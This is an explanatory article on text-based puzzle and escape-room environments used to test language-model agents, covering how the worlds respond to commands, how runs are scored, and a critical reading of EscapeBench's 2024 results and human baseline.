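# Text-based puzzle environments for testing language-model agents on exploration, tool use and crafting

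## What is a text-based puzzle environment?

A text-based puzzle environment is a program that simulates a small world of rooms and objects, describes it in words, and changes it in response to commands. People have played such programs as games since the 1970s. Researchers now use them to test language-model agents, in which a language model reads the descriptions and chooses the commands.

The opening of *Zork*, one of the best-known text games, shows how these environments work, and *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018) reproduces it. The program prints that the player is in a field west of a white house, with a small mailbox nearby. The player types "open mailbox", and the program prints that there is a leaflet inside. The player types "take leaflet", and the program prints "Taken." Each turn consists of an observation (the description), an action (the command) and a reply, which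 becomes the next observation.

*EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a set of escape-room games that follow the same pattern, with longer observations. One scene, meaning a place linked to other places, is the underneath of a van. The text describes a stepladder and a licence plate with a screw at each corner. It then lists what the player can act on (the plate), where the player can go (the back of the van) and what is in the player's bag (some rusty keys and an oily rag). The plate is an item, an object fixed in its scene. The keys and the rag are tools, objects that the player can collect and use elsewhere. In one run GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, tried the keys on the plate, which has no keyhole. The sensible move is to go and look for a screwdriver to remove the screws.

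### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text, writes more text, and stops. It becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, runs it in a loop. The harness includes the prompts and any memory. The environment sends an observation, and the harness adds it to the record of the game and passes the record to the model. The model writes a command, usually after a little reasoning, and the environment carries it out and sends back the result. This repeats until the game ends or the agent reaches its step budget, the largest number of actions allowed in one run.

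The model's internal parameters do not change between turns, so all its information about the current game has to be in its context window, the text it can process at once. The window holds the standing instructions, the latest observation and as much of the game's history as the harness keeps. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a suite of text-adventure tests, formats this record as a chat, with the game's text as user messages and the model's commands as assistant messages.

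Harnesses differ a good deal in how much of the past they keep. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), a test on 25 commercial text adventures, keeps every observation, piece of reasoning and command for up to 500 steps. The record can pass 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The basic EscapeBench agent sees only its last ten steps. Its bag appears in full at every turn, so it cannot lose track of a tool it has picked up, but it has to go back to see a number it read on a wall thirty steps ago.

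### From text adventures to test environments

Will Crowther, a programmer and caver, wrote *Colossal Cave Adventure* in 1975 and 1976. The player types commands of one or two words to find treasures in a cave system modelled on part of Mammoth Cave in Kentucky. Don Woods enlarged the game in 1977 and added a points system, which researchers found useful forty years later. *Zork*, begun at MIT the same year, has hundreds of locations and a parser (the part of the program that interprets commands) that can handle whole phrases, such as an order to put two objects in a case.

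TextWorld (Côté and colleagues, 2018) can generate new games with a chosen number of rooms, objects and steps to the goal. Jericho, introduced in *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019), provides a software interface to existing games written for human players, such as *Zork*, and measures success by the games' own points. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) offers household chores, such as washing an apple and putting it in the fridge, in both a text version and a matching visual simulator. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) offers 30 kinds of school-science task across ten locations. In one task, the agent wires a fork into a circuit to find out whether it conducts electricity.

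These four systems were designed mostly for agents that learn by playing thousands of games. Language models have changed how the game worlds are used more than the worlds themselves. A model can now play a game it has never practised, and TALES tests models this way on 122 tasks, drawn from all four systems and some other games.

Escape-room environments came later than other text-based puzzles. EscapeBench, which appeared in December 2024, has 36 game settings in which the agent must escape by finding, using and combining objects. VisEscape followed in 2025 and uses images as well as text. *AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates 270 tasks in which the agent inspects objects, calls functions and uses the results in later calls. The functions are real pieces of software that decode a message or do arithmetic. Guo, Li and colleagues call them "tools", as much of the literature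 on agents does, but they are not objects in the game like the keys and rags in EscapeBench.

The number of steps needed to finish a game varies widely between environments. Cui and colleagues report that the average walkthrough, a written list of actions that completes a game, has about 6 steps for their ALFWorld tasks, 14 for TextWorld, 42 for ScienceWorld and 87 for Jericho. In EscapeBench, a player who already knew every answer would need about 108 steps.

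### Why text

Text-based environments take less work to build than visual ones, and agents can train in them faster. Designers don't have to draw a room or simulate a hand gripping a doorknob because, as Côté and colleagues point out, the agent can open a door with a single command. Shridhar and colleagues found that training an agent in the text version of their household was seven times faster than training it in the visual one. The main expense is now the model rather than the environment, and even that is modest, with Qian and colleagues putting the cost of running one commercial model through all 36 settings at 50 to 60 dollars.

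A text-based puzzle environment is also repeatable. Most text adventures are deterministic, so the same commands produce the same results. For exceptions such as *Zork I*, Jericho lets researchers fix the random seed. A program can save the exact state of the world and return to it. The model's responses can still vary, so Qian and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, while Cui and colleagues run each model five times.

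The third advantage, automatic checking, matters most for a test. The program holds a complete record of its own world, so it can check whether a door is open without needing a judge. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent melting ice on a stove, over a campfire or by leaving it on the counter. The simulator registers liquid water in each case. *FlashAdventure* (2025) lacks access to such a record because its agents play 34 browser games only by looking at the screen and clicking. Scoring them automatically required a second AI agent, which clicks around in the finished game to see what the first one achieved. This second agent agreed with human judges 94% of the time.

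Cui and colleagues also argue that using plain English should remove doubt about why an agent failed. Many tests of agents require commands in computer code or some other rigid format, which makes it hard to tell poor planning from trouble with the format. I would make a weaker claim, because players of text games also have to guess which phrases the parser will accept, which Côté and colleagues count among the genre's biggest difficulties.

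Text also leaves out sensory and spatial detail. EscapeBench has none of the visual and sound clues of a real escape room, and Wang and colleagues skipped science topics that depend on fine spatial detail. In ALFWorld, an agent trained in text completed 35% of chores in unfamiliar rooms when it played in text, but 10% when it had to see and move in the visual simulator. With perfect vision and movement supplied, it completed 26%. Much of the loss therefore came from seeing and moving rather than deciding what to do.

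### The formal description

The standard mathematical description of such a world is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the state itself. Côté and colleagues write the process as a list of seven elements, (S, A, T, Ω, O, R, γ), and each has a counterpart in an escape room.

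| Element | Meaning | In an escape room |
|---|---|---|
| S, states | Every complete condition the world can be in | Where the player is, what the bag holds, which locks are open, what lies in unopened drawers |
| A, actions | The commands open to the agent | Move, click, apply a tool, type something in, craft |
| T, transition rule | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | A screwdriver frees the plate; a key does nothing |
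| Ω, observations | Every text the agent could receive | Scene descriptions and replies |
| O, observation rule | Which text the agent receives in a given state | The drawer's contents appear only once it is open |
| R, reward | A number for each action in each state | Credit for progress, or for getting out |
| γ, discount factor | A number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less | A preference for escaping sooner |

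At turn t the world is in state sₜ and the agent takes action aₜ. The world then moves to state sₜ₊₁ with probability T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the agent receives a new observation and a reward rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ). The agent aims to maximize the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten turns away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The discount matters when an agent learns from reward, but tests of language models that have finished training usually report plain progress or success instead. These tests need not show the model its score. *FlashAdventure*, for example, hides its record of milestones from the player.

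The agent needs a memory because the environment is partially observable. Côté and colleagues give the example of a locked blue chest. The room looks the same whether or not the agent passed a blue key earlier, but the right action differs, so the agent needs the whole history of observations and actions to choose well.

An agent can use that history to keep probabilities for things it cannot see. Suppose a knife is equally likely to be in any of four drawers, so each has a probability of 1/4. If the agent finds one empty, the probability for each of the other three rises to 1/3. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) adds a component that tracks such probabilities to agents in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, and the agents can query it for an object's likely location. This suits those worlds because the main uncertainty in them is where objects are.

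An escape room hides how objects work together as well as where they are. The agent may have the soap in its bag and the handbag in front of it without knowing that one can be used on the other. In the table's terms, it lacks part of T as well as part of the state. Cui and colleagues contrast this with classical problem solving, which assumes that the solver starts with a list of possible actions and their rules. A language-model agent has to infer many of these from the environment's replies, helped by what it already knows about everyday objects such as soap.

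An agent can rarely solve a text-based puzzle by trying every possible action. Hausknecht and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of 700 words allows 700⁴, or about 240 billion, four-word commands, of which perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment. EscapeBench has only five kinds of action, but there are still many combinations of tools and items. With ten tools and five items, an agent can apply a tool to an item in 50 ways and pair two tools in 45 ways, not counting the codes it could type into locks.

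### Exploration, tool use and crafting

Qian and colleagues chose escape rooms because the player knows the final goal, to get out, but not how to reach it. The agent therefore cannot write a full plan at the first turn and has to discover the smaller goals by trial and error. It also often has to use objects in unusual ways, such as prying open a lid with a wooden stick. Qian and colleagues draw on the psychologist Robert Sternberg, who divided intelligence into analytical, practical and creative parts. They argue that existing tests cover the first two and neglect the creative part.

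It is less certain whether an escape room measures creativity in general, because an EscapeBench item accepts only the tools or inputs its designers specified. An ingenious alternative they did not foresee will fail, whereas ScienceWorld gives an agent more freedom in how it handles ice. The escape room does test a narrower ability, which is working out from the descriptions and replies how someone else intended an item to be used.

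*FlashAdventure* raises a different objection, that escape-room tests are too short to show whether an agent can act on something it learned long before. People needed an average of 258 steps in EscapeBench, compared with 1,142 in the browser games. *FlashAdventure* attributes the short length to games being written specially for research. The difference in length is real, but this explanation fits EscapeBench poorly because its designers worked from existing online escape games.

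Three abilities are in play in these games, and an agent can be good at one and poor at another.

Exploration is acting to find something out, such as what a scene contains, where a passage leads or how an object responds. An agent that opens one kitchen drawer after another in search of a knife is exploring, even when most of the drawers are empty. Because exploration can look like wasted effort to an observer, Cui and colleagues don't automatically count unproductive steps as strategic errors. Whether a step is an error depends on what the agent already knew.

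Tool use is applying a collected object to an item to change the item. An ordinary example is opening a lock with a key. In one EscapeBench puzzle, the agent has to rub soap on a handbag's rusty zipper to make it slide. Soap is normally used for washing, but it works here because it is slippery. A use that an object's properties make possible, whether or not it is the usual one, is called an affordance.

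Crafting means combining objects the agent holds into a new one, according to a recipe, the rule for which ingredients produce which object. In another EscapeBench puzzle, the agent grinds chalk with a pestle to get powder. This changes only the contents of its bag. The agent then applies the powder to a dirty mirror to reveal a fingerprint, lifts the print with tape, and uses it to open a safe. An agent that never thinks of grinding the chalk cannot reach the later steps, even if it could have solved them.

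## How does the simulated world respond to an action?

EscapeBench records every object in the game and its current state. When the agent acts, the program looks for a rule that links the action to the object's state. If it finds one, it updates the record and prints a message. Otherwise the world stays the same. The designers write the rules by hand for each game, and a puzzle is a chain of these rules in which one change makes the next possible.

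### Scenes, tools and items

Qian and colleagues describe each game in a text file with entries for its scenes, tools and items.

Each scene's entry lists its name, description, objects and links to other scenes. For example, one scene is a hallway with a blocked path ahead, a locked cabinet on the left and a corridor to the right. Choosing the link "To the cabinet close-up" takes the agent to a second scene, where it can act on the cabinet. The links join the scenes into a graph. The agent crosses one link per action and gets no map, so fetching something from a distant scene takes several steps.

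A tool is either visible or hidden, and it has one or more states. Each state has a description and a list of the objects that work with the tool in that state. In one example, a silver key is hidden in a chest until the player opens the chest. The key is rusty at first, and only lubricant works on it. Applying lubricant puts the key into its second state, in which it is shiny and opens a safe. In the file, the shiny key is the same tool in a different state, though a player might think of it as a new object made from the old one.

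An action on an item can also change other objects. For each state of the item, the file lists the actions that have an effect, the changes they trigger and the message the program prints. A digital lock, for example, needs a card in its first state and the code 1672 in its second. The correct code puts the lock into its third and last state and opens a cabinet door. The file labels the printed message a "reward", although it is text and not the number R of the formal description.

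### What the agent can do and what it reads

The agent has five actions.

| Action | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Move | move(To the cabinet close-up) | Takes the agent to a neighbouring scene |
| Click | click(chest) | Examines or operates an item |
| Apply | apply(key, safe) | Uses a tool from the bag on an item in the scene |
| Input | input(1672, digital lock) | Types letters or digits into an item |
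| Craft | craft(lubricant, key) | Combines two tools from the bag |

The agent's standing instructions explain these actions with examples. Each observation lists what the agent can act on, because some things in a scene's description can't be interacted with. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, once tried to click the decoration around a van door when only the door was listed.

The ten-step record shows where the agent was, what it did and how the program replied, but not old scene descriptions. The agent therefore can't see a clue in a scene's description after leaving the scene, but it can see a clue in a reply for ten more steps.

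The model then reasons in writing and chooses an action. If the action fails, the game normally reports only that it failed, though the easier versions of each game add a clue.

### One room from start to exit

The key, the safe and the digital lock from Qian and colleagues' examples fit together into one small room with a few invented details: the safe holds the card, the code is on the frame of a portrait, and the way out is behind the cabinet door. The five actions include no command for picking things up, so in this room clicking a visible tool puts it in the bag.

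The agent starts in the hallway with an empty bag. The hallway contains a chest, a safe, a portrait and a can of lubricant. The digital lock and the cabinet door are in the cabinet close-up, one move away. The key is hidden in the chest and the card in the safe.

| Step | Action | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | click(chest) | The chest opens and the rusty key becomes visible |
| 2 | click(key) | The key goes into the bag |
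| 3 | click(lubricant) | The lubricant goes into the bag |
| 4 | craft(lubricant, key) | The key goes from rusty to shiny |
| 5 | apply(key, safe) | The safe opens and the card becomes visible |
| 6 | click(card) | The card goes into the bag |
| 7 | click(portrait) | Nothing changes, but the reply mentions the number 1672 on the frame |
| 8 | move(To the cabinet close-up) | The agent is now in front of the lock |
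| 9 | apply(card, digital lock) | The lock goes from needing a card to needing a four-digit code |
| 10 | input(1672, digital lock) | The lock reaches its last state and the cabinet door opens |
| 11 | click(cabinet door) | The agent leaves and the game ends |

The rules fix most of this order. An agent that tries the key on the safe straight after step 2 will fail, even though it has the right key. If the environment reports only that the action failed, the agent cannot tell this near miss from a hopeless attempt, such as using the key on the portrait.

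The portrait is different because no rule depends on it. The program records the state of the objects but not what the agent has found out, so an agent that already knew the code could skip step 7 and finish in ten steps.

An agent that looks at the portrait too early may lose the clue. If it clicks the portrait first and then does everything else in order, it will need the code at step 10, when the reply from step 1 is still in its ten-step record. But two wasted actions before then would push that reply out, and the agent would have to go back to the hallway and click the portrait again.

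### How many actions are possible?

An agent with t tools in its bag and i items within reach can apply a tool to an item in t × i ways and pair two tools in t(t − 1)/2 ways, if order doesn't matter. The room has three tools and five items across its two scenes, which makes 15 applications and 3 pairs. Three of these 18 combinations have an effect: the lubricant with the key, the key with the safe, and the card with the lock.

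An agent could find all three by trying every combination. It would have to repeat some combinations after each success, because the key that fails to open the safe when rusty will open it when shiny. Ten tools and five items give 95 combinations, so a game with 30 such puzzles in a row would need at most 2,850 attempts, not counting clicks and walking. A simple program with no understanding of keys or safes could make that many attempts.

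Applying and crafting test how efficiently an agent finds the right combination, since trying every combination would eventually work. People finish a game in far fewer steps than an exhaustive search could take. The environment gives a hint after 50 steps without progress. An agent trying 95 combinations in random order, with only one correct, would find it within 50 tries just over half the time.

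A typed code in EscapeBench can contain letters and digits, so a four-character code has 36⁴, or about 1.7 million, possible values even if case is ignored. An agent that knows the code is four digits would still need about 5,000 guesses on average to find it among 10,000 possibilities, so it has to work the code out from a clue.

In one of Qian and colleagues' puzzles, the player has a licence plate reading "May California 2011", a magazine marked "CA 06" and a lock that takes eight digits. The answer is 05062011, with 05 for May and 06 in place of California. An eight-digit lock has 100 million possible codes, but a player who has found the three parts can arrange them in only six ways. GPT-4o found the right parts but put them in the wrong order, giving 05201106. In a real game, a few more guesses would have opened the lock.

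Agents need the most hints for the input and craft actions, relative to how often a game requires them. Qian and colleagues attribute the difficulty of input to the huge number of possible strings, which fits the count above. That cannot explain the difficulty of crafting, because ten tools make only 45 pairs. They attribute it instead to the creativity that crafting demands.

### Free text, listed actions and function calls

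In a traditional text adventure, the agent would also have to guess whether the parser accepts "oil the key", "put lubricant on key" or both. *NAIL* (2019), which presents a program for playing unfamiliar text adventures, calls these games "perhaps the least friendly user interface of all time". But its analysis of walkthroughs for 188 games shows that most commands follow a few patterns, as in "climb tree", "search under bed" and "unlock chest with key". Every command of six or more words had a shorter equivalent.

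Even an agent that knows the command patterns has millions of commands to choose from. Hausknecht and colleagues extract templates such as "put _ in _" from each game, so that an agent only has to fill in the blanks. A typical game has 200 templates and 700 words, which makes about 98 million commands. If a hundred of them would change something at a given moment, a random choice has about a one-in-a-million chance of being one of them.

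*Plant in Cupboard, Orange on Table, Book on Shelf* (Jordan, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025) describes how a household game processes a typed command. The program stores the world as a set of facts, such as which room the plant is in and whether the cupboard is open. It first checks whether the command fits its grammar. It then checks the conditions for the action and stops if one fails. Otherwise, it deletes the facts that are no longer true, adds the new ones and reports the result. The command "take potted plant" always fits the grammar, but it works only where there is a potted plant. An agent should rephrase a command that fails the grammar check, but rephrasing won't help if the plant is in another room.

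Some environments list the commands that work, so the agent doesn't have to guess. To make the list, Jericho saves the game, fills each template with the objects at hand and tries every resulting command. It records which commands changed the world and restores the saved game after each trial. With 200 templates and ten objects, this can take 20,000 trial commands per turn, and *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023) reports that it makes the environment much slower. *AgentBoard* (2024), a set of tests for agents, lets the agent request the list in Jericho games by typing "check valid actions".

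A list of working commands can also reveal the solution. Suppose the agent in the escape room has the rusty key and the lubricant in its bag. Only combining these two tools or moving to the cabinet would now change the world, so an agent with the list would hardly need to think about rust. The list would leave out the portrait, because clicking it prints the code without changing the world. Cui and colleagues class such lists as privileged information, which the agent could not have obtained within the game. The list in EscapeBench reveals less because it names the objects the agent can act on but not the combinations that work.

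A model can also act by calling functions with named parameters, as in Guo and colleagues' AgentEscapeBench. Function calls can also help when models writing free text do not stop after one command. Cui and colleagues found that several Claude models released after Claude Opus 4.6 often typed a command and then continued with an imaginary game, including the program's replies, which they later treated as fact. In a check of Jericho games, 478 of 1,100 responses from Claude Opus 4.8 were like this, and its average score on matched games fell from 38.9% to 5.3%.

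Cui and colleagues therefore had these models submit each command through a function. To see whether the function gave an advantage, they also tested Claude Opus 4.6 both ways. It scored 61.2 with the function and 60.4 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. The later Claude Opus 5.5 can play by typing commands directly.

### Feedback, tolerant parsers and dead states

Two worlds with the same interface can respond very differently to a mistake. Cui and colleagues compare five environments in this respect. One of them, TextWorldExpress, is a version of TextWorld that runs about a thousand times faster, partly because its parser is simpler.

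| Environment | Explains why an action failed | Accepts similar wordings | Has dead states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TextWorldExpress | Yes | No | Yes |
| ALFWorld | No | No | No |
| ScienceWorld | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jericho | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Informative feedback gives the reason for a failure. If the agent tries the key on the safe and is told that the key is too rusty to turn, it can stop looking for another key and start looking for oil. Detailed feedback can also make a code easy to guess. A lock that marked each of its four digits right or wrong would take at most ten tries, because the agent could enter 0000, then 1111 and so on, noting where each digit belongs. AgentEscapeBench gives this kind of feedback on the parameters of a failed function call.

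A tolerant parser treats similar phrases as the same command, so the agent wastes fewer steps on wording. In Jericho, which has a tolerant parser, Cui and colleagues found that 9.7% of commands from strong models without extended reasoning still produced a parser error, compared with 6.9% for models that reason at length before answering. Most of these agents' difficulties must therefore come from something other than wording.

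ALFWorld has neither feature. When a command fails, the agent cannot easily tell whether it chose the wrong words or the wrong action. Weaker models do badly in ALFWorld. GPT-4o mini scores 0% in ALFWorld and 56.5% in TextWorld, and Llama 3.3 70B scores 15% and 69.6%. The missing feedback may be part of the reason, but ALFWorld also gives no credit for partial progress, which would lower weak models' scores regardless of feedback. Several of the strongest models score 100% in both environments, so they can evidently manage without explanations, at least in tasks that take about six steps.

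A dead state is one in which the agent can no longer complete the game without a restart. The escape room has none, because a failed action changes nothing. It would have one if the can held only one squirt of lubricant and the agent could waste it on the portrait. The key would then stay rusty and the safe shut, but the agent could keep clicking and moving until its step budget ran out. Some ScienceWorld tasks have dead states, and the agent can restart the game on command, but it first has to recognize that it is stuck.

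EscapeBench as a whole seems to have no dead states either. Its hints come from one fixed list of actions that completes the game, and a stuck agent always receives the first action on the list that it has not yet taken. These hints would fail if an earlier mistake could make that action impossible. An EscapeBench agent can therefore try all 95 combinations of its tools and items and lose only time. In a world with dead states, an attempt might use up an object the agent needs later, so the agent has to consider what an action could destroy before trying it.

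## How is a run scored, and what did the first escape-room results show?

Every EscapeBench run ends with an escape because the environment gives a stuck agent the next step. Every model would have a 100% success rate, so Qian and colleagues measure how much help an agent needs and how many actions it takes.

### The five measures

An agent makes progress in EscapeBench when it collects a new tool or completes a key step, an action required to finish the game. Each time, the 50-step wait for a hint restarts. All five measures depend on this rule.

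| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Hints used | All hints in one game |
| Total steps | All actions in one game |
| Early exit progress | The share of the game's tools and key steps that the agent gets through before its first hint |
| Tool hints | Hints for collecting a tool, also given as a share of the game's tools |
| Key-step hints | Hints for a key step, also given as a share of the game's key steps |

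Qian and colleagues treat the first two as the main measures. The last two count hints for tools and hints for key steps, which together make up all the hints counted in the first. Early exit progress is how far the agent had got when it received its first hint, although the agent keeps playing afterwards.

Hints follow a fixed order, whatever the agent is working on. An agent stuck on a safe might get a hint to pick up a rope in another room, which would count as a tool hint. The split between tool hints and key-step hints is therefore only a rough guide to what the agent found difficult.

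### Scoring one run

The small room with the rusty key has three tools (the key, the lubricant and the card) and six key steps: opening the chest, oiling the key, opening the safe, using the card on the lock, entering the code and leaving through the cabinet door. That makes nine pieces of progress, if moves between scenes don't count.

| Steps | What the agent does | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
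| 1–3 | Opens the chest, takes the key and takes the lubricant | 3 of 9 |
| 4–53 | Tries the rusty key on everything, clicks the portrait, types guesses into the lock and returns to the hallway | 3 of 9 |
| Hint | The environment tells it to combine the lubricant and the key | 3 of 9 |
| 54–56 | Oils the key, opens the safe and takes the card | 6 of 9 |
| 57–58 | Moves to the cabinet and uses the card on the lock | 7 of 9 |
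| 59–61 | Goes back to the portrait to reread the code, then returns | 7 of 9 |
| 62–63 | Enters the code and leaves | 9 of 9 |

The agent took 63 steps, compared with 11 for the direct route, and needed one hint. That hint was for one of the six key steps (17%), and the agent needed no tool hints. Its early exit progress was 3 out of 9 (33%). The agent read the code on the portrait during its long stall, but learning information earns no credit under the rule.

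If the agent had oiled the key one action earlier, at step 53, the environment would have given no hint and the run would have taken 62 steps. Early exit progress would have risen from 33% to 100%, although the two runs are almost identical. Averaging over many games smooths out such jumps, but this measure is not very informative for a single run.

### Hints and steps are almost the same measure

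An agent gets a hint after 50 actions without progress, so an agent that needs more hints will nearly always take more steps. GPT-4o averaged 10.3 hints and 724 steps per game, and about 515 of those steps were spent stalled before a hint.

The same holds for the other models. The model with the fewest hints used 9.0 and took 690 steps, while the one with the most used 32.2 and took 1,950. That is 54 extra steps for each extra hint, and the rule itself accounts for 50 of them. Ranking models by steps mostly repeats the ranking by hints, so agreement between the two rankings is not independent evidence.

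The step count also depends on how long the designers chose to wait before giving a hint. Qian and colleagues found that models that had gone 15 steps without progress rarely made any more without a hint. If the environment had given hints after 20 steps, most models would probably have needed about as many hints but far fewer steps. GPT-4o's total would have fallen to about 415 steps, while with a 100-step wait it would have been about 1,240. *FlashAdventure* used a 100-step wait in a detective game where the model reached only one milestone in 1,000 turns without hints.

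Comparisons with perfect play therefore need some care. Qian and colleagues write that some models take up to 20 times as many steps as the most efficient solution. The highest figure in their results is about 18 times, and it would have been about 9 times with a wait of 20 steps.

### The 2024 results

Qian and colleagues tested twelve models on 36 settings (12 games, each in three versions). The table gives the averages for their basic agent. They also tested an agent with two added modules, and it generally needed fewer hints. The fourth column subtracts 50 steps for every hint and is not one of their measures.

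| Player | Hints | Steps | Steps minus 50 per hint | Early exit progress | Tools needing a hint | Key steps needing a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.0 | 690 | 242 | 29% | 5% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 10.3 | 724 | 209 | 25% | 9% | 24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1 | 824 | 271 | 24% | 10% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.5 | 982 | 256 | 19% | 12% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.2 | 1,002 | 243 | 16% | 9% | 39% |
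| Qwen2.5 72B | 16.5 | 1,103 | 278 | 12% | 21% | 32% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 24.0 | 1,573 | 373 | 12% | 34% | 46% |
| Ministral 8B | 25.3 | 1,557 | 291 | 9% | 30% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-LLM 67B | 25.5 | 1,558 | 283 | 7% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9 | 1,543 | 250 | 10% | 29% | 56% |
| Phi-3 medium | 32.2 | 1,871 | 262 | 7% | 49% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2 | 1,950 | 340 | 7% | 56% | 54% |
| People | 4.3 | 258 | 41 | 60% | 1% | 12% |
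| Ideal run | 0 | 108 | 108 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

People did much better than any model. They got through 60% of a game before their first hint, about twice as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and used half as many hints.

Of the models tested, the large commercial ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best. Larger models tended to do better, but DeepSeek-LLM, with 67 billion parameters, needed about as many hints as two models with 8 billion. The averages have no margins of error, so the small difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o doesn't show which was better.

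The stronger models needed most of their help with key steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed a hint for one tool in twenty, but for more than one key step in five. Qian and colleagues explain that a model can often collect tools by exploring at random, while key steps require creative reasoning. This explanation fits the stronger models, but the weakest ones also needed hints to collect about half of the tools, so they had a more basic problem. The smallest models often attempted invalid actions, and a model that does this will use many hints however inventive it is, so the hint count is a poor measure of creativity for the weakest models.

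The hint percentages imply that an average game has about 34 key steps and 25 tools, or 59 pieces of progress. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's nine hints had been evenly spaced, the first would have come after about six pieces, or 10% of the game, but it came after 29%. These averages could mean that the early parts of the games are easier than the later ones, or that the hints are concentrated in a few hard games while the agent gets a long way unaided in others.

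Qian and colleagues report in their abstract that current models achieve "only 15% average progress without hints". This is the mean early exit progress of all twelve models (14.7%). It depends heavily on which models they included, since the four commercial models in the table (counting GPT-4o mini) average 23% and the other eight average 10%. The agents did not play whole games without hints, though, and some might have got further if the environment had let them keep trying after the fiftieth failed action.

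These results are for models from 2024. Nobody appears to have published EscapeBench results for models from 2025 or 2026, so the current gap between people and models on these games is unknown. It has probably narrowed a great deal, since the strongest recent models complete every task in some of the simpler text worlds.

A result from a different game gives a rough idea of recent performance. In *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, the game's designer reports that Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, solved a whole dungeon in 76 turns, where perfect play takes 48. The model had the most trouble with a magnifying glass, spending seven failed turns on it and trying three wrong theories. It took about 1.6 times the ideal number of turns, compared with 6.4 times for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.4 times for people in EscapeBench. But this was one run of a shorter game by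 another designer, so the ratios cannot show how Claude Opus 5 would do in EscapeBench.

### How reliable is the human baseline?

Qian and colleagues surveyed the human players after the experiment and found that nearly all had tried escape games before, with an average of 5.6 sessions in physical rooms. Of the players, 20% called themselves skilled, 40% chose "Might Be" and 40% chose "Not Really". They found no significant difference in performance between these groups in the logs, which they attribute to the trial and error that the games require.

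The survey report does not give the number of participants. Shares of 20%, 40% and 40% could come from a group as small as five or ten, in which only a very large difference between skilled and unskilled players would be significant. A game can take a person up to an hour, and Qian and colleagues say that a large study was beyond their scope. They call the result "a fair approximation" of average human reasoning in unfamiliar conditions.

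The human numbers also don't fit the hint rule. If people had received a hint only after 50 actions without progress, their 4.33 hints would account for about 217 of their 258 steps, leaving 41 for everything that counts as progress. An average game has about 34 key steps, so people would have had about seven steps left to collect some 25 tools. They could have done some of the necessary walking during the stalls, but they could not have collected tools then, because collecting a tool would have ended the stall. A single action, such as crafting, might occasionally count as both a key step and a new tool, but 41 steps is still far too few to be plausible.

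Averaging cannot explain the discrepancy. If every hint in every game follows 50 unproductive steps, the average number of steps must be at least 50 times the average number of hints, plus the average number of productive steps.

The most likely explanation is that people received hints sooner than the models did, perhaps when they asked for them. Qian and colleagues do not say which hint rule applied to people. If people needed at least the ideal 108 steps when they were not stuck, the remaining 150 steps would allow an average wait of at most 35 steps per hint.

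Earlier hints would make people's step count too low, because each stall would have ended sooner. They would also tend to make the hint count too high and early exit progress too low, since a person who got help after 20 steps might have found the answer without it by the fiftieth. On those two measures, people's true lead over the models of 2024 would then be at least as large as the published one.

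People would still have taken fewer steps than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though by a smaller margin, if they had waited 50 steps for each of their 4.33 hints and had matched its 242 steps the rest of the time. Their total would have been about 459 steps, well below its 690. The models could also remember only their last ten steps, so the results compare people with this particular agent rather than with the underlying models.

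### Other ways to score a game

Most other environments give no hints during a run. Many runs therefore fail, and the scoring rule has to cover unfinished games. The simplest rule, used in ALFWorld, scores each run as either a success or a failure.

Success rate doesn't distinguish between agents when a game is too hard for any of them to finish. In a camping-themed escape room in *FlashAdventure*, four set-ups each had a success rate of 0% after 1,000 steps, but their milestone scores, which measure partial progress, ranged from 4% to 41%. Without hints and with a budget of 50 steps, the imagined run in the room with the rusty key would also score 0% for success, though the agent would have made a third of the necessary progress.

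Points, as in Jericho, give partial credit. Cui and colleagues convert each game's score to a scale from 0 to 100. This score can differ sharply from the success rate. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of prompting a model to reason, including one that asks it to consider its situation relative to the goal before every action. With that prompt, GPT-4o scored an average of 53.2 points in Jericho games but succeeded in only 35% of them. Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to reason about its next action at each turn, scored 12.8 points and never succeeded.

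The choice of scoring rule can change which method ranks first. In ScienceWorld, Kim and colleagues compared making one plan at the start with reasoning before every action. For GPT-4o mini, the single plan earned slightly more points (51.8 against 49.1) but completed slightly fewer tasks (35.5% against 37.0%).

Defining success by points can also mislead. If a run counts as successful once the agent has 50 points, an agent could reach 50 and then die by walking off a cliff, and the run would still count even though it never finished the game. "Success" in a table of results may therefore mean either finishing the game or only reaching a set score.

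A scorer must also choose between the highest score during a run and the score at the end. A ScienceWorld agent that reached 60 points, got into a dead state and restarted just before its budget ran out could finish with almost no points. Its highest score would reflect its earlier progress, but not that it got stuck. Phan and colleagues let agents in TextQuests save the game and return to an earlier point, as human players do before trying something risky. Using the final score could penalize an agent for going back, even if that was the right decision.

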